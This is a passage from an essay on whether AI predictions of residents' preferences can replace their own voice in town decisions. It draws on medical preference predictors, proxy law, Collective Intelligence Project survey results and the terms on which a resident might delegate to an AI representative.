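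Many people fall somewhere between Rosa and a patient in a coma. Someone with dementia may be able to say that she hates the noise of the road but not to compare two traffic plans. The care worker can answer some questions but not a thousand a year. Others have ignored three messages. If the town doesn't predict these people's preferences, it may not count them at all, so the instrumentalist's argument is most persuasive here. The medical ranking suggests that the town should use whatever they can say or have already said, predict only the rest, and drop the prediction as soon as they answer for themselves.

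Funer and Hempeler report the argument that patients may have preferences about how others work out their wishes. Some would want their daughter to decide even if a computer could predict their wishes more accurately. An instrumentalist who cares about giving people what they want has to count this preference too. A perfect model would sometimes predict that a person would strongly prefer to be asked, and the instrumentalist would then have a reason to ask.

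### What people want AI to do in local decisions

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, has some evidence of how common that wish is. In the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, it asked 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI in community decisions. It recruited them through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They were mostly urban and used to digital tools, and 67% were under 35, so the results don't represent any country's population.

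CIP separates AI that helps people decide from AI that takes over part of the decision. The main results are below. Where CIP reports the number of respondents, roughly a thousand people answered each question.

| Role of the AI | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | Would be more likely to take part if an AI sent a report on how a decision would affect their household | 77.2% |
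| Helps | Would most like an AI that explains the issues while they decide | 49.7% |
| Helps | AI should look for common ground whenever that might be useful | 38.0% |
| Takes over | Would be comfortable with an AI representing their arguments | 26.6% |
| Takes over | Would make common ground found by AI the basis for new rules | 13.5% |
| Takes over | Would be comfortable with an AI attending a meeting in their place | 9.5% |
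| Takes over | Would most like an AI to decide on their behalf | 3.7% |

The two results on common ground are the most informative to compare, because the AI does the same task in both. Support falls by almost two-thirds when the AI's output is the basis for rules rather than for discussion.

CIP came close to asking about a perfect model when it asked people to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Many respondents agreed that humans should make the decision because humans are the ones it affects. But accuracy in sentencing isn't the same as accuracy about what people want, and CIP didn't report any question about estimating how much people care.

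CIP interprets the results as showing that the public rejects "democratic surrender", but the figures are more mixed. Only 8.4% wanted another human to decide for them, so people seem to object to anyone deciding on their behalf, not especially to AI. Another 33.0% would rather have an AI apply existing rules and reach an answer quickly than go to a longer meeting. CIP counts this as support for assistance, though it sounds much more like an AI deciding. And 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives.

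Paid survey respondents may also be unusually willing to give their opinions. Even so, 48.7% said that one of the main things keeping them from having a say was that their view wouldn't change anything. Asking Rosa to fill in a form doesn't respect any worthwhile right if nobody will act on her answers.

A survey can't settle whether people have a right to speak for themselves. But if respondents say they don't want AI inferences to replace their answers, it is hard to argue for doing so on the ground that people want it.

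### Handing over the right to speak

About a quarter of CIP's respondents would let an AI represent their arguments, and a right to speak for their own priorities needn't stop them. Rosa could tell an AI representative to put the damp first, ignore the car park and handle everything else as it thinks she would. That instruction states her priorities, so she has spoken for herself, though in general terms and not issue by issue.

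Rosa does have to give the instruction herself, though. If a perfect model predicted that she would agree to let it speak for her, and the town treated that prediction as permission, she still wouldn't have authorised anything, just as the man in the earlier example isn't engaged because he would have said yes. Anyone who thinks a prediction can't replace Rosa's vote has the same reason to think it can't replace her consent to a representative.

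The law on medical proxies offers a model for the terms on which someone else may speak for a person. As *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) explains, a patient can use a lasting power of attorney to appoint a legally binding proxy whose powers begin only when the patient loses capacity. Yet *I Wish I Knew* reports that designated proxies don't seem to be more accurate than other surrogates in judging what the patient wants. People may appoint proxies because they overestimate how well their families know them, but they may also care who speaks for them for reasons other than accuracy.

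Human proxies don't always think they should defer to the preferences of the person they represent. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients. Twenty-one supported the idea of a predictor, but a major theme was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how to make the decision. An AI representative could follow a person's preferences more closely, provided that its operator didn't also claim the right to decide.

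Earp and colleagues also suggest getting consent for each type of data, so a patient could allow the use of an interview but not of her social media posts. They describe a proposal in which the predictor fills in an advance directive while the patient is still well enough to approve or change it. Once approved, the prediction becomes a stated wish, which ranks above an inferred one.

Rosa's terms should be easier to change than a patient's because she never loses capacity. She should be able to take back a single decision or the whole arrangement, and she would need to hear about each important decision early enough to do so. The arrangement should also expire unless she renews it, since what she told a representative at 25 may be a poor guide to what she wants at 45. John Stuart Mill argued that people can't sell themselves into slavery in the name of freedom, because the sale would end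 the freedom that was supposed to justify it. The same objection applies to giving up one's political voice permanently, though that is far less drastic.

The choice also has to be free. If the landlord repaired flats faster for tenants who accepted a representative, Rosa's agreement wouldn't mean much. People who refuse a representative should have a form short enough to finish. Otherwise, the care worker will have to delegate because she has no time to fill it in.

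Even on these terms, Rosa can waive only her own claim. The drivers never agreed to let a model decide how much the tenants care, and they are still entitled to a procedure they can check and challenge. Delegation also changes politics for those who don't use it. If nearly everyone in town had a representative, a driver trying to win over his neighbours would find few who were following the issue. The exchange that Lazar and Manuali value would disappear, even though every delegation was voluntary. A town could limit this by asking residents to decide the biggest questions themselves, such as the annual budget, and leaving the smaller ones to representatives.
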